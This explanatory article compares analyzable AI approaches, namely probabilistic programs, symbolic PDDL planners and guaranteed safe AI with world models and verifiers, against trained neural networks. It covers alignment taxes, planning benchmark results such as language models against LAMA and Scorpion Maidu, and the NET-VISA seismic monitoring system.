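# How analyzable AI approaches measure up against trained neural networks

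## What is compared, and how the gap is measured

The most capable AI systems now in use are trained neural networks, or have one at their core. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on millions or more numerical weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs match many examples or earn a high reward. No single weight has a stated meaning, so engineers can test the system but cannot tell from its weights what it will do in a case they have not tried.

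Some AI safety researchers would rather build advanced AI with analyzable approaches than with trained neural networks. In an analyzable approach, the system's working parts have a stated meaning, so people or tools can check what the system will do. These approaches include probabilistic programs, which define how likely various events are so that an algorithm can calculate the odds of anything a user asks about; symbolic planners, which search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal under written rules; synthesized programs, which a search procedure assembles from a small set of instructions; and formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it does what its designers required.

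### Two proposals

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants AI to be "well-founded". In *Community Perspective*, an interview by Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that supports the work, he says this means people can rigorously understand how a system works, what knowledge and goals it has, and what it will do. *Safe AI* (Russell, 2023) describes how to build such a system. Designers build it on a language with precise meaning, such as a probabilistic programming language, and derive the properties of the whole system from well-defined components and the way they fit together. The system runs on verified software, within a digital ecosystem where hardware runs only software that carries a safety certificate.

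The same set of slides contains a very small probabilistic program about Sybil attacks, in which one dishonest person opens many accounts on a website and uses them to vouch for one another. In the program, the site has about a thousand people, give or take a factor of ten, and roughly 95 per cent of them are honest. An honest person has one account, and a dishonest person has about a hundred, again give or take a factor of ten. When two accounts with the same owner trade, one recommends the other with probability 0.99. A general-purpose inference algorithm uses these assumptions and the site's records to infer the probability that two accounts belong to the same person. An auditor who thinks dishonest people usually have ten accounts can find that line and change the number.

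An engineer could also train a neural network for this job. She would collect accounts that investigators had already labelled genuine or fake, describe each one as a list of numbers, and adjust the network's weights in training until its outputs matched the labels. The network might well catch more cheats. But no weight stands for the number of accounts a cheat holds, and an auditor who disagrees with an output can't fix it by changing a line of code.

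Russell explains why the field still trains networks. In ERR Novaator's interview *TI pioneer*, he compares networks to circuits, which people stopped wiring for each calculation once they had programming languages. He says programs are far more powerful but brittle. A small change usually stops a program from working, so it is very hard to improve one gradually, as training improves a network. He considers it an open research question whether anyone can design programming languages without this weakness. In Hindustan Times' *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, he also complains that the industry is "stuck in a paradigm", which would mean that part of today's gap is due to investment.

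Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, start from a different place, although Russell is one of the paper's 17 authors. They care less about how developers build the AI than about what comes with it. A guaranteed safe AI system, on their definition, carries a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together:

- A world model is an explicit description of how the system's surroundings change, including in response to what the system does.
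- A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For a heating controller it might require that the temperature never exceeds 50 degrees.
- A verifier establishes, relative to the world model, how far the system meets the specification.

The guarantee may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or a weaker result: an estimate that converges to such a bound as computing time grows. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to be conservative where it cannot be exact.

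When the guarantee is a proof, nobody has to understand it, because a proof checker can verify it. The checker is a small trusted program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Dalrymple and colleagues put its size at a few hundred lines of human-written code. Finding the proof can take enormous effort, and an opaque AI system may be what finds it. The system's opacity doesn't matter, because the checker rejects a faulty proof regardless of who or what produced it.

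However, a proof of safety "relative to the world model" depends on how well that model represents reality. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, since somebody must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if the model cannot predict the temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to account for the remaining error. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then a system with a proof of safety over *n* steps is safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this bound is about 90 per cent over 100 steps but about 37 per cent over 1,000, so even a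 correct proof may guarantee little over a long run if the model is slightly wrong.

### The objection

Even if an analyzable AI approach works, a developer that adopts it may end up with a product that does less, costs more or arrives later than a rival's neural network, in which case customers will go to the rival. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes this as a problem for AI safety proposals more generally, because unaligned systems, which do not reliably pursue what people intend, may outcompete aligned ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company already risks losing market share to less cautious competitors when it delays a release for additional testing, a far smaller sacrifice than changing the design.

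Researchers call the extra cost of the safer choice a safety tax or alignment tax. According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe system if the tax is zero, while at the maximum tax the safe system is useless and the choice is between unsafe AI and none. The entry also reports two responses from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which are for developers and governments to find the will to pay the tax or for researchers to reduce it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that an expensive safety measure creates an incentive to skip it, but they argue that specifications and verification methods, once they exist, can serve many AI systems, so the cost for each new one falls. They give no figures for this forecast.

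In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson treats the commercial value of safety proofs as a reason to doubt the proposal. A proof that a drone cannot crash would be worth a great deal of money today, even without any worry about advanced AI, so if such proofs were remotely practical, he argues, examples would come to mind at once. The reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles as present or near-future applications, which is a narrower claim than the one Dickson attacks.

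Competition does not always discourage safety, either. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build on a provider's AI system bear safety-related costs and will pay more for a safer system, so competition among them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. The model assumes that these firms are alike, and it concerns how much a provider spends on safety, which is a smaller decision than whether to give up neural networks.

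### Three arrangements

Few real proposals compare a pure program with a pure network. Three arrangements are possible, and they differ in what an inspector can examine.

A network-free system is written and run without any neural network. Russell's Sybil program can work this way, using its hand-written statements and a standard inference algorithm, and everything in it can be inspected.

In a network-written system, the part that runs is a program, proof or model that a neural network wrote. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Tegmark proposes extracting what a network has learned into code, verifying the code, and deploying it in place of the network. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise suggest that language models could write probabilistic programs to serve as world models. The network remains opaque, but it is not part of the running system, and inspectors can examine everything that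 is. A person or tool must still do the examining, which is a large task for a program of a million lines.

A mixed system still runs a neural network, alongside a symbolic part that plans, constrains or checks. In a self-driving car, for example, a network might detect pedestrians in camera images while conventional software plans the route, watches for conditions outside the car's design limits and, if necessary, hands over to a simple backup controller. Inspectors can check the planning rules and the handover, but they cannot check in the same way whether the network will detect a pedestrian. If the network misses the pedestrian and classifies the road as empty, the planner will drive on, even if it has been proved correct.

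Guaranteed safe AI is compatible with all three. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly take no position on how developers produce the core AI, and they accept a verified output even if the system that produced it is uninterpretable. One practical reason they separate the world model from the system that acts is that a readable description of the world may be easier to obtain than a readable agent. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a good strategy for playing it.

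### Putting a number on the tax

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, describes three alignment taxes, or disadvantages of aligning a model. A performance tax is a lower score than that of the unaligned baseline. A development tax consists of researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback. His rough guess for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions, is 5 to 20 per cent of GPT-3's development cost. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a raw trained model and having one aligned enough to release. It was about nine months for GPT-3 and had fallen to about three by the time he wrote. A tax can also be negative, as when people in human evaluations preferred, on average, an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

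Leike's examples all concern further training of a neural network. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the general performance that a model loses through fine-tuning on safety data. Replacing the network is a much bigger step, so the term is used here in its wider sense of the extra cost, lost performance or delay that comes from choosing the safer system over the less safe alternative.

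Benchmark points are hard to translate into money, so Leike converts them into computing. When a safer system scores below the baseline on a task, it gets more computing per run until it matches the baseline's score. The tax is the percentage increase in computing, T = 100 × (C′/C − 1), where C and C′ are the amounts the safer system uses per run before and after the increase.

His first example is best-of-2, in which the system produces two answers to every question and keeps the better one. Producing two answers takes twice as much compute as producing one, so C′/C is 2 and the tax is 100 per cent.

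Leike's second example contains a slip. The safer system needs best-of-4 on only a tenth of its tasks, and Leike multiplies 4 by 10 per cent to get a tax of 40 per cent. But the system would have produced one of those four answers anyway, so only three are extra. Over ten tasks it produces 13 answers where the baseline produces ten, so the tax is 30 per cent. (It would be 40 per cent if the system produced one answer, discarded it and then produced four more.) In his first example, Leike counted only the extra answer. Counting both would have put the tax for best-of-2 at 200 per cent.

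The acceptable size of the tax depends on the use. Leike thinks even 10 per cent might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who reach a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers. He thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research inside a laboratory, since those systems have no competitors. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), developers are more likely to implement a safety technique that is simple to add to their existing training pipelines and does little damage to general capabilities. This puts proposals to do without the network altogether at a disadvantage.

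### Four ways to measure a gap

Leike's conversion works only if more computing can recover the lost score, and with analyzable systems it often can't. For example, a bigger computer will not help a planner handle rain if its input language has no term for rain. One number is therefore not enough to measure the gap, and four are useful.

The most familiar measure is the performance gap, the difference in score when both systems get the same time and computing. A second, which Leike uses, is the cost of reaching the same score with each system. A third is years of lag, the time since neural networks first reached the score that the analyzable system reaches today. Kokotajlo similarly distinguishes performance, cost and date competitiveness, but these three categories omit scope, the share of tasks that an approach can attempt at all. Scope matters a good deal in this dispute because even defenders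 of analyzable approaches concede that it is limited. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the framework as a good fit for electrical grids and supply chains but a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety.

An invented example shows how far the four can diverge. A delivery company tests a symbolic planner and a neural network on 1,000 scheduling jobs, giving each one minute of computing per job on the same machine. The planner can attempt only 600 of the jobs because its input language cannot express some conditions in the other 400.

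| Measure (all figures invented) | On the 600 jobs that both can attempt | On all 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Score at equal budget | Planner 95%, network 85% | Planner 57%, network 80% |
| Planner's cost at the network's score | 15 seconds per job, a quarter of the network's | No amount of computing is enough |
| Planner's lag | None; the planner is ahead | Three years, since networks first reached 57% three years ago |
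| Scope | 100% for both | Planner 60%, network 100% |

The middle column favors the planner and the right column favors the network, and both are accurate. The company's decision depends on the 400 jobs. If a dispatcher can handle them by hand, the planner may be the better purchase. The lag is the distance to a past network, and the planner will not necessarily close it in three years, or ever.

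### What makes a comparison fair

The two systems should get the same inputs. A symbolic planner usually works from a tidy description of the problem written by a person, while a neural network may have to start from a photograph or a paragraph of text. If the planner then wins, some of its success is due to that person's work. Testers can give both systems either the raw input or the description, but in either case they should count the hours spent writing the description as development time.

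The tasks should be written after both systems are finished, which rules out two problems. If a network was trained on much of the public internet, its training data may include the test tasks and their solutions, in which case its score partly measures memory. Analyzable systems have a similar problem when their designers adjust the rules using the same tasks on which they later report results.

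Baselines should be strong. Researchers who spend months tuning their own method and then run an old network on its default settings learn little about the gap. Results also become outdated, since beating a language model from 2023 does not show that a method can beat one from 2026.

Finally, testers should state how much computing, elapsed time and money each system was allowed, and how many attempts. A system with ten attempts per task has ten times the budget of a system with one, as the best-of-2 calculation shows. Testers should report fixed costs separately, because training a large network is very expensive but covers a wide range of tasks, whereas experts may have to write a new world model for each field a planner works in.

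Even a test that meets all these conditions can miss what customers care about. While OpenAI was training the first InstructGPT, the model's scores fell on some standard benchmarks for question answering and translation, and further work recovered most but not all of the loss. But Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to models of similar size without the additional training.

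## Symbolic planners against language models

Planning allows an unusually clean comparison. A symbolic planner and a language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, can start from the same file, and a separate program can check both results. Most of the evidence concerns classical planning, the simplest form of the problem, in which the planner is given the whole starting situation and every action has exactly the effects listed in its description.

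### How a planner finds a plan

Experts usually write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file lists the object types, the predicates (facts that can be true or false, such as "the truck is at the garage") and the actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold for the action to be possible, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A task file adds the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that turns the initial state into one where the goal holds.

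Suppose a truck is at a garage and has to take a package from a warehouse to a shop. The only roads run from a quarry to the garage, from the garage to the warehouse and from the warehouse to the shop, and the truck can drive them in both directions. Three actions are enough:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from X to Y | Truck at X; road between X and Y | Truck at Y | Truck at X |
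| Load at X | Truck at X; package at X | Package in truck | Package at X |
| Unload at X | Truck at X; package in truck | Package at X | Package in truck |

At the start, the truck is at the garage, where there is nothing to load, so it can drive either to the quarry or to the warehouse. A planner could try both, and then every action that each one makes possible. That works here because the truck can be in four places and the package in five (the same four, or inside the truck), which makes only 20 states. With ten trucks and ten packages, the same four places allow about 300 quadrillion states, so a planner needs a way to identify which are worth exploring.

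The planner uses a heuristic, a quick estimate of how many actions remain. A common one solves an easier version of the problem, in which facts can become true but never become false. With the truck at the warehouse, the estimate is three more actions (load, drive to the shop, unload), and with the truck at the quarry, it is five. The planner therefore explores the warehouse first and soon has a plan of four actions. These estimates can be too low. If the truck also had to finish at the garage, the real plan would take six actions, but the estimate at the start would still be four, because in the easier version the truck never stops being at the garage.

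LAMA, a common baseline in studies of language models, combines this heuristic with a second one based on landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point. In the example, the package must at some point be in the truck. According to *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025), LAMA begins with greedy searches, which always follow the lowest estimate and so tend to find a plan quickly. It spends any remaining time on searches that also count the actions already taken, which can produce a shorter plan.

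### What the guarantees cover

A planner is sound if every plan it returns works, complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists, and optimal if no other plan costs less than the one it returns. LAMA is sound and complete but not optimal. Optimal planners often use A\* search with a heuristic that never overestimates the remaining cost. This lets them rule out every lower-cost plan, but the search usually takes much longer.

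When a complete planner searches every possibility without finding a plan, it proves that none exists, which matters for safety. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the example of an analyst who wants to certify that no sequence of steps would let an attacker into a network. But completeness assumes enough time and memory. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, as *WORKSWORLD* (2026) notes, so no known algorithm is fast on every problem, and planners often run out of time before they find a plan or prove that none exists.

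All three guarantees hold only relative to the written model. Suppose the model of the delivery problem omits the rule that the truck must be at the shop to unload there. The planner will then return a three-action plan: drive to the warehouse, load the package, and unload it at the shop. The plan is valid and as short as possible under that model, but in reality the package would never reach the shop. The world models of guaranteed safe AI have the same weakness.

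Soundness is the easiest of the three guarantees to provide, because a checker can supply it. The standard checker, VAL, steps through a plan, tests every precondition and compares the final state with the goal. As with a proof checker, the source of the plan makes no difference. A language model paired with VAL is a network-written system whose plans anyone can check before they are carried out. VAL cannot supply the other two guarantees, because rejecting a plan does not show whether a different one would have worked, and a plan it accepts may not be the shortest.

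### The results up to 2025

For several years, symbolic planners consistently outperformed language models. *PlanBench* (2022) introduced a set of tests based largely on Blocksworld, in which a robot arm restacks blocks one at a time, and found that even GPT-4 fell short on most of them. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that a sound planner called LPG could quickly correct language models' faulty plans, so the models seemed more useful for assisting a planner than for replacing one.

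In September 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues tested language models on 600 Blocksworld problems of three to five blocks. The best ordinary model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 per cent. When they replaced the familiar words with misleading ones, leaving the logic of the problems unchanged, no ordinary model reached 5 per cent. OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, solved 97.8 per cent with the familiar words, 52.8 per cent with misleading words and 37.3 per cent with random strings. On 110 larger problems with up to 20 blocks and the familiar words, it solved fewer than a quarter.

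The planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in every version, taking about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer. Running 100 problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and practically nothing with the planner.

The same paper made 100 of the problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal. The o1-preview model correctly called 27 of them unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19, and produced a full and necessarily wrong plan for the other 54. VAL would catch the wrong plans, but a user would still not know that the goal was impossible to achieve.

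Goebel and Zips gave nine language models 93 problems from five domains of older planning competitions and compared them with Fast Downward in its LAMA configuration, with ten minutes per problem. The planner solved 97.85 per cent, and the two best models, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in its "thinking" mode, solved 63.4 per cent each. Results varied widely by domain. Most of the models solved every elevator problem, which may have been in their training data. In Tidybot, where household robots tidy objects that can block one another, no model solved more than one of the 19 problems, while the planner solved 17.

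### The comparison on 360 new tasks

The most careful test so far reverses the earlier finding. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the tasks in training. The tasks are much harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. The researchers first released the results in November 2025 and added newer models in 2026.

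Every language model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and a task counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan. The planners were LAMA and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, each with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Any valid plan counted, regardless of length.

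Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. The symbolic planners Scorpion Maidu, DecStar and LAMA solved 234, 227 and 204. Within two years, OpenAI's models went from solving none of the tasks with GPT-3.5 to 20 with GPT-4.1 and 205 with GPT-5.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
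| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: paint a pattern on tiles | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: run an elevator | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: collect samples and images | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes to targets | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: gather tools and tighten nuts | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
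| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 tasks | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

The totals are close, but the two kinds of system do well in different domains. In Rovers, LAMA solved 34 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16, while in Childsnack, Gemini solved 44 and the best planner solved 31. Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do best where the plan repeats a pattern.

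Spanner shows why such domains can trouble a planner. In its standard version, each spanner works only once and the worker cannot walk back for another. A heuristic that assumes facts never become false treats one spanner as enough for every nut, so it does not guide LAMA to pick up a second. Someone who understands the story would pick up all of them. The elevator domain, by contrast, is easy to search because fetching the passengers one at a time always works, but the plan may run to more than a thousand steps and a single mistake ruins it. All three planners solved all 45 tasks, while Gemini missed nine. GPT-5 produced one valid elevator plan of 1,729 steps, so length alone does not make these models fail.

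A user can run several planners on the same task. The published table gives only totals by domain, but these set a lower bound on how many tasks the planners solve together, since a group solves at least as many tasks in each domain as its best member. For the three planners the bound is 29 + 31 + 21 + 45 + 34 + 22 + 38 + 33 = 253. For all seven language models in the study, including Gemini 3 Pro with slightly higher scores in two domains, it is 35 + 44 + 26 + 36 + 16 + 15 + 45 + 30 = 247. Both totals are minimums, so they don't establish which group is ahead, but they do show that the three planners together beat the best single language model. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to the three planners raises the minimum to 282, which favors using both approaches over using either alone.

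Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name in the files with a random string. Planners ignore the meaning of names, so their scores stayed the same. GPT-5's score fell from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1's from 157 to 93, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 245 to 231. In its reasoning text, Gemini often recognised four of the domains anyway, for instance identifying Sokoban from the grid and the pushing. Familiarity doesn't explain much of its score, however, because it had a net loss of seven tasks in the four domains it recognised and also in the four it never identified.

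The gap of 11 tasks between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu is weak evidence that one is better than the other. Each model had only one attempt. When the names were scrambled, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more tasks in Transport and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more in Blocksworld. Scrambling is unlikely to help, so differences of that size within a domain are probably due to chance. It is safer to treat the best language model and the best planner as about equal on these tasks.

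### Newer models and harder problems

Later tests give conflicting results, sometimes for the same model. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in Blocksworld and all 48 in Grippers, where robots carry objects between rooms. The planner OPTIC solved 45.8 per cent of the Blocksworld problems and 64.6 per cent of the Grippers problems within five minutes, and Fast Downward solved 27.1 and 14.6 per cent. But the paper used problems chosen because they were hard for planners, and a set chosen to be hard for language models might well have reversed the result.

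*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 42.3, 64.2 and 6.2 per cent on three other domains, while Claude 4.6 scored 56.1, 97.9 and 60.5 per cent. Both scored lower on all three than Fast Downward combined with a small language model that wrote the problem in PDDL.

PlanBench no longer separates the best models from planners. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave newer models four of its test sets as plain-language descriptions. Gemini-3-flash solved about 97 to 99 per cent on its own. GPT-5.4 solved between 7 and 49 per cent on its own, and between 90 and 100 per cent when it wrote PDDL for a planner. GPT-5.4's low scores are hard to reconcile with GPT-5's results on the far harder competition tasks. The grading may be part of the reason, because in this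 study another language model compared each plan with a reference answer, and most planning problems have many correct answers.

The evidence is much thinner beyond classical planning. A real delivery company has to plan around fuel, which requires numbers, and opening hours, which require time. Corrêa and colleagues leave numeric and temporal planning as an open challenge. *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* (2026) tests planners on problems that combine the two, but only against other planners. The parity found in 2026 is therefore limited to tidy problems with complete descriptions. It may not hold in working logistics, where either approach could be ahead.

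### Computing cost and short plans

Planners still use far less computing power than language models. Corrêa and colleagues ran each planner on one processor core, where it typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors, over a hundred times the planners' allowance, and the researchers estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy. Three planners on three ordinary cores outscore Gemini 3.1 Pro with far less computing. By Leike's measure, the alignment tax on these 360 tasks is therefore negative, as long as somebody has already written the problem in PDDL.

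The planners have a less clear advantage in elapsed time. On the hard problems in *SafeGen-LLM*, GPT-5.2 took about 102 seconds on average, while Fast Downward averaged more than 200 seconds and usually ran out of time.

Planners also still do better than language models at optimal planning, where Corrêa and colleagues call their advantage decisive. Nobody has shown how a language model alone could guarantee that its plan is the shortest. But an optimal planner can run out of time before it finds a plan. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on very large Blocksworld problems with a special structure. An optimal planner, A\* with the LM-Cut heuristic, solved none of them within its 60-second limit. As the number of goal blocks rose to about 25, LAMA either failed or returned longer and longer plans.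 Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks.

The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, report figures that fall short of their claim that Gemini tracks the optimum with near-perfect precision. In the series with growing numbers of goal blocks, about 58 per cent of Gemini's plans were valid, but it solved only 21 per cent of the problems optimally, so nearly two-thirds of its valid plans were longer than necessary. When each tower held two goal blocks instead of one, the share of optimal solutions fell to 10 per cent, and valid plans were typically 25 to 35 per cent too long.

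The special structure also makes the problems easier than their size suggests. No wanted block lies in the same tower as another, so the shortest plan is to clear each wanted block and then stack them. Clearing takes two actions for every block on top, and stacking takes two for every wanted block after the first. If two blocks are wanted, one with seven blocks above it and the other with three, the shortest plan has 2 × (7 + 3) + 2 = 22 actions. A programmer could write a few lines of code that solve every such problem optimally. Gemini seems to have found this method by itself, which is impressive. But running general-purpose planners for 60 seconds is a weak test of what symbolic methods can do here.

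Smaller language models have particular trouble with questions about landmarks and about whether a state can be reached at all. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave open models with up to 27 billion weights 1,040 questions about the parts of planning. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the answers about single steps, such as whether an action is possible and what it changes, but helped little with landmarks and reachability. Those questions matter for showing that a system can never enter a dangerous state. The models were far smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the finding may not apply to the strongest models.

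### Who writes the model

Every comparison on PDDL files starts after people have decided which objects and facts matter, written each action's preconditions and effects, and tested the result for omissions like the missing line about unloading at the shop. La Malfa and colleagues call this design work a bottleneck in the wider use of verifiable planning. It is the largest part of the effort that planners require, but published data on how many person-hours it takes seems to be lacking.

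The amount of expert work a symbolic planner needs depends on how often the problem changes. A delivery company can write its domain file once and generate a new task file from its order database every morning. If it later buys electric vans, an expert has to add batteries, charging points and charging times, and the company may also need a different planner. In the tests in *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+*, some planners could not handle one of the domains because they do not support delayed effects, and the two fastest planners led in different domains.

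A language model can start from a paragraph of ordinary English, without a PDDL model. But the plan validator VAL needs a PDDL model as much as a planner does, so a company that avoids the expense of writing one can't use VAL to check its plan. The plan may be plausible, but the company has no proof that it works, whether it is for a robot or a warehouse.

Language models can write some of a planner's input, just as they can write heuristics for planners. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models on goals that video game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92 per cent correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96 per cent. The models translated only the goal, which is the shortest part of a planning problem, and people had already modelled the domain. *TESS* (2026) reports that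 most methods that use language models to write the domain or task files are still largely confined to small classical problems and struggle with large numbers of objects. Even the best of the six models got one goal in 25 wrong. In such cases the planner finds a correct plan for the wrong goal, and VAL accepts the plan.

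## Probabilistic programs against neural networks

A classical planner needs a complete description of the starting situation, but outside a test set, a system usually has to infer that situation from incomplete and noisy evidence. Probabilistic programs do this in a way that people can inspect, which is why they are central to Russell's proposal for well-founded AI. They have been tested against neural networks less often than planners have, and their best-known practical success was against software that was not a neural network.

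### Running a simulator backwards

A probabilistic program is a simulator that makes random choices. To simulate an hour at an earthquake monitoring station, it might first choose whether an earthquake happens, and then whether the station's detector goes off. In inference, a user enters what the detector actually did, and an algorithm calculates which earlier choices probably led to it.

Moore and Russell (2017), in *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, write Bayes' rule as p(z|x) ∝ p(z)p(x|z), where z is a possible description of the world and x is the data. The prior, p(z), is the probability of the description before anyone sees the data. The likelihood, p(x|z), is the probability of the data if the description is true. Multiplying the two for each description, then scaling the results to add up to one, gives the posterior, p(z|x), which is the probability of the description given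 the data.

Suppose an earthquake happens in 1 per cent of hours. The detector goes off in 90 per cent of the hours with an earthquake and in 5 per cent of the hours without one, perhaps because a lorry drives past. If the detector goes off, the product is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 for an earthquake and 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 for no earthquake. The posterior probability of an earthquake is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15 per cent. Earthquakes are so rare that a false alarm is still the better explanation. More stations of the same kind change the answer quickly:

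| Evidence (invented figures) | Earthquake: prior × likelihood | No earthquake: prior × likelihood | Posterior probability of an earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector goes off | 0.009 | 0.0495 | 15% |
| Two go off | 0.0081 | 0.0025 | 77% |
| Three go off | 0.0073 | 0.0001 | 98% |
| Two go off and a third stays silent | 0.0008 | 0.0024 | 26% |

An inspector can check every number in this model, see why the silent station matters, and find the hidden assumption that false alarms at different stations are independent. If a storm sometimes shakes two stations at once, false alarms will coincide more often than the model predicts, and 77 per cent will be too high even though the arithmetic is correct. The answer depends on the quality of the model, just as a planner's answer depends on its domain file.

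### Why inference is slow

With two hypotheses, an algorithm can try both. It could also run the simulator 100,000 times and keep only the runs in which the detector went off. About 900 of these would contain an earthquake and 4,950 would not, which gives 15 per cent again. Methods that estimate probabilities from random samples are called Monte Carlo methods.

This simple version fails when there are many unknowns. A realistic seismic program has to infer the latitude, longitude, depth, time and magnitude of each event. If each of these could take 100 values, there would be 10¹⁰ possible descriptions of one event and 10²⁰ of two, so almost no random run would resemble the real recordings.

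Practical algorithms therefore search for probable explanations. Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from one complete guess and proposes small random changes to it. In the simplest version, it accepts any change that makes the guess more probable. If a change makes the guess half as probable, it accepts the change half of the time. Accepting some less probable guesses lets it escape from a mediocre explanation. After enough steps, it will have spent time on each explanation in proportion to that explanation's posterior probability. But it is often hard to tell how many steps are enough, and the algorithm can stay near one explanation for a long time without finding a better one. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps many guesses, called particles. As evidence arrives, it copies the probable ones and drops the improbable ones.

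In either case, the program defines an exact answer but the computer only approximates it, and the approximation can be wrong even if the program is right. Zhou, Gothoskar and colleagues (2023), in *3D Neural Embedding Likelihood*, tracked a sugar box in a video as it passed behind a cracker box. With 400 particles, which are guesses about the box's position, the system covered the places where the hidden box could be and found it when it reappeared. With about 50, it would lose the box. An auditor therefore has to check the inference as well as the program's code.

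### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies on a worldwide network of stations to detect secret explosions. Software at each station turns the recorded ground motion into a list of detections, each with an arrival time, a strength and a direction. A second program works out which detections came from the same event, and where and when it happened. Global Association, the older software for this step, uses hand-written heuristics.

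NET-VISA replaces the heuristics with a probabilistic program. The program specifies where events tend to occur, how long seismic waves take to reach each station, and how often a station misses a wave or reports a false one. An algorithm then repeatedly changes a list of events and keeps the changes that make the list more probable given the detections. According to Moore and Russell, NET-VISA missed 60 per cent fewer events than Global Association and located events much more accurately. They also point out that seismologists can improve the system just by refining its model.

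Supporters of probabilistic programs often mention this result first, but it compares NET-VISA with Global Association, which is not a neural network. The 60 per cent figure shows that an explicit model with proper inference can beat heuristics on an important task, but not how NET-VISA would compare with a trained neural network.

The gains look smaller in daily use. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues (2023) report in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* that adding NET-VISA to Global Association increased the number of events in a bulletin reviewed by human analysts by about 4.6 per cent, or seven events a day. This is compatible with a 60 per cent cut in missed events. If the old software misses 100 of 1,000 real events, a 60 per cent cut in misses lengthens the list from 900 to 960, an increase of less than 7 per cent. Analysts would also have found some of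 those 60 by hand, so the reviewed bulletin would grow by less than that.

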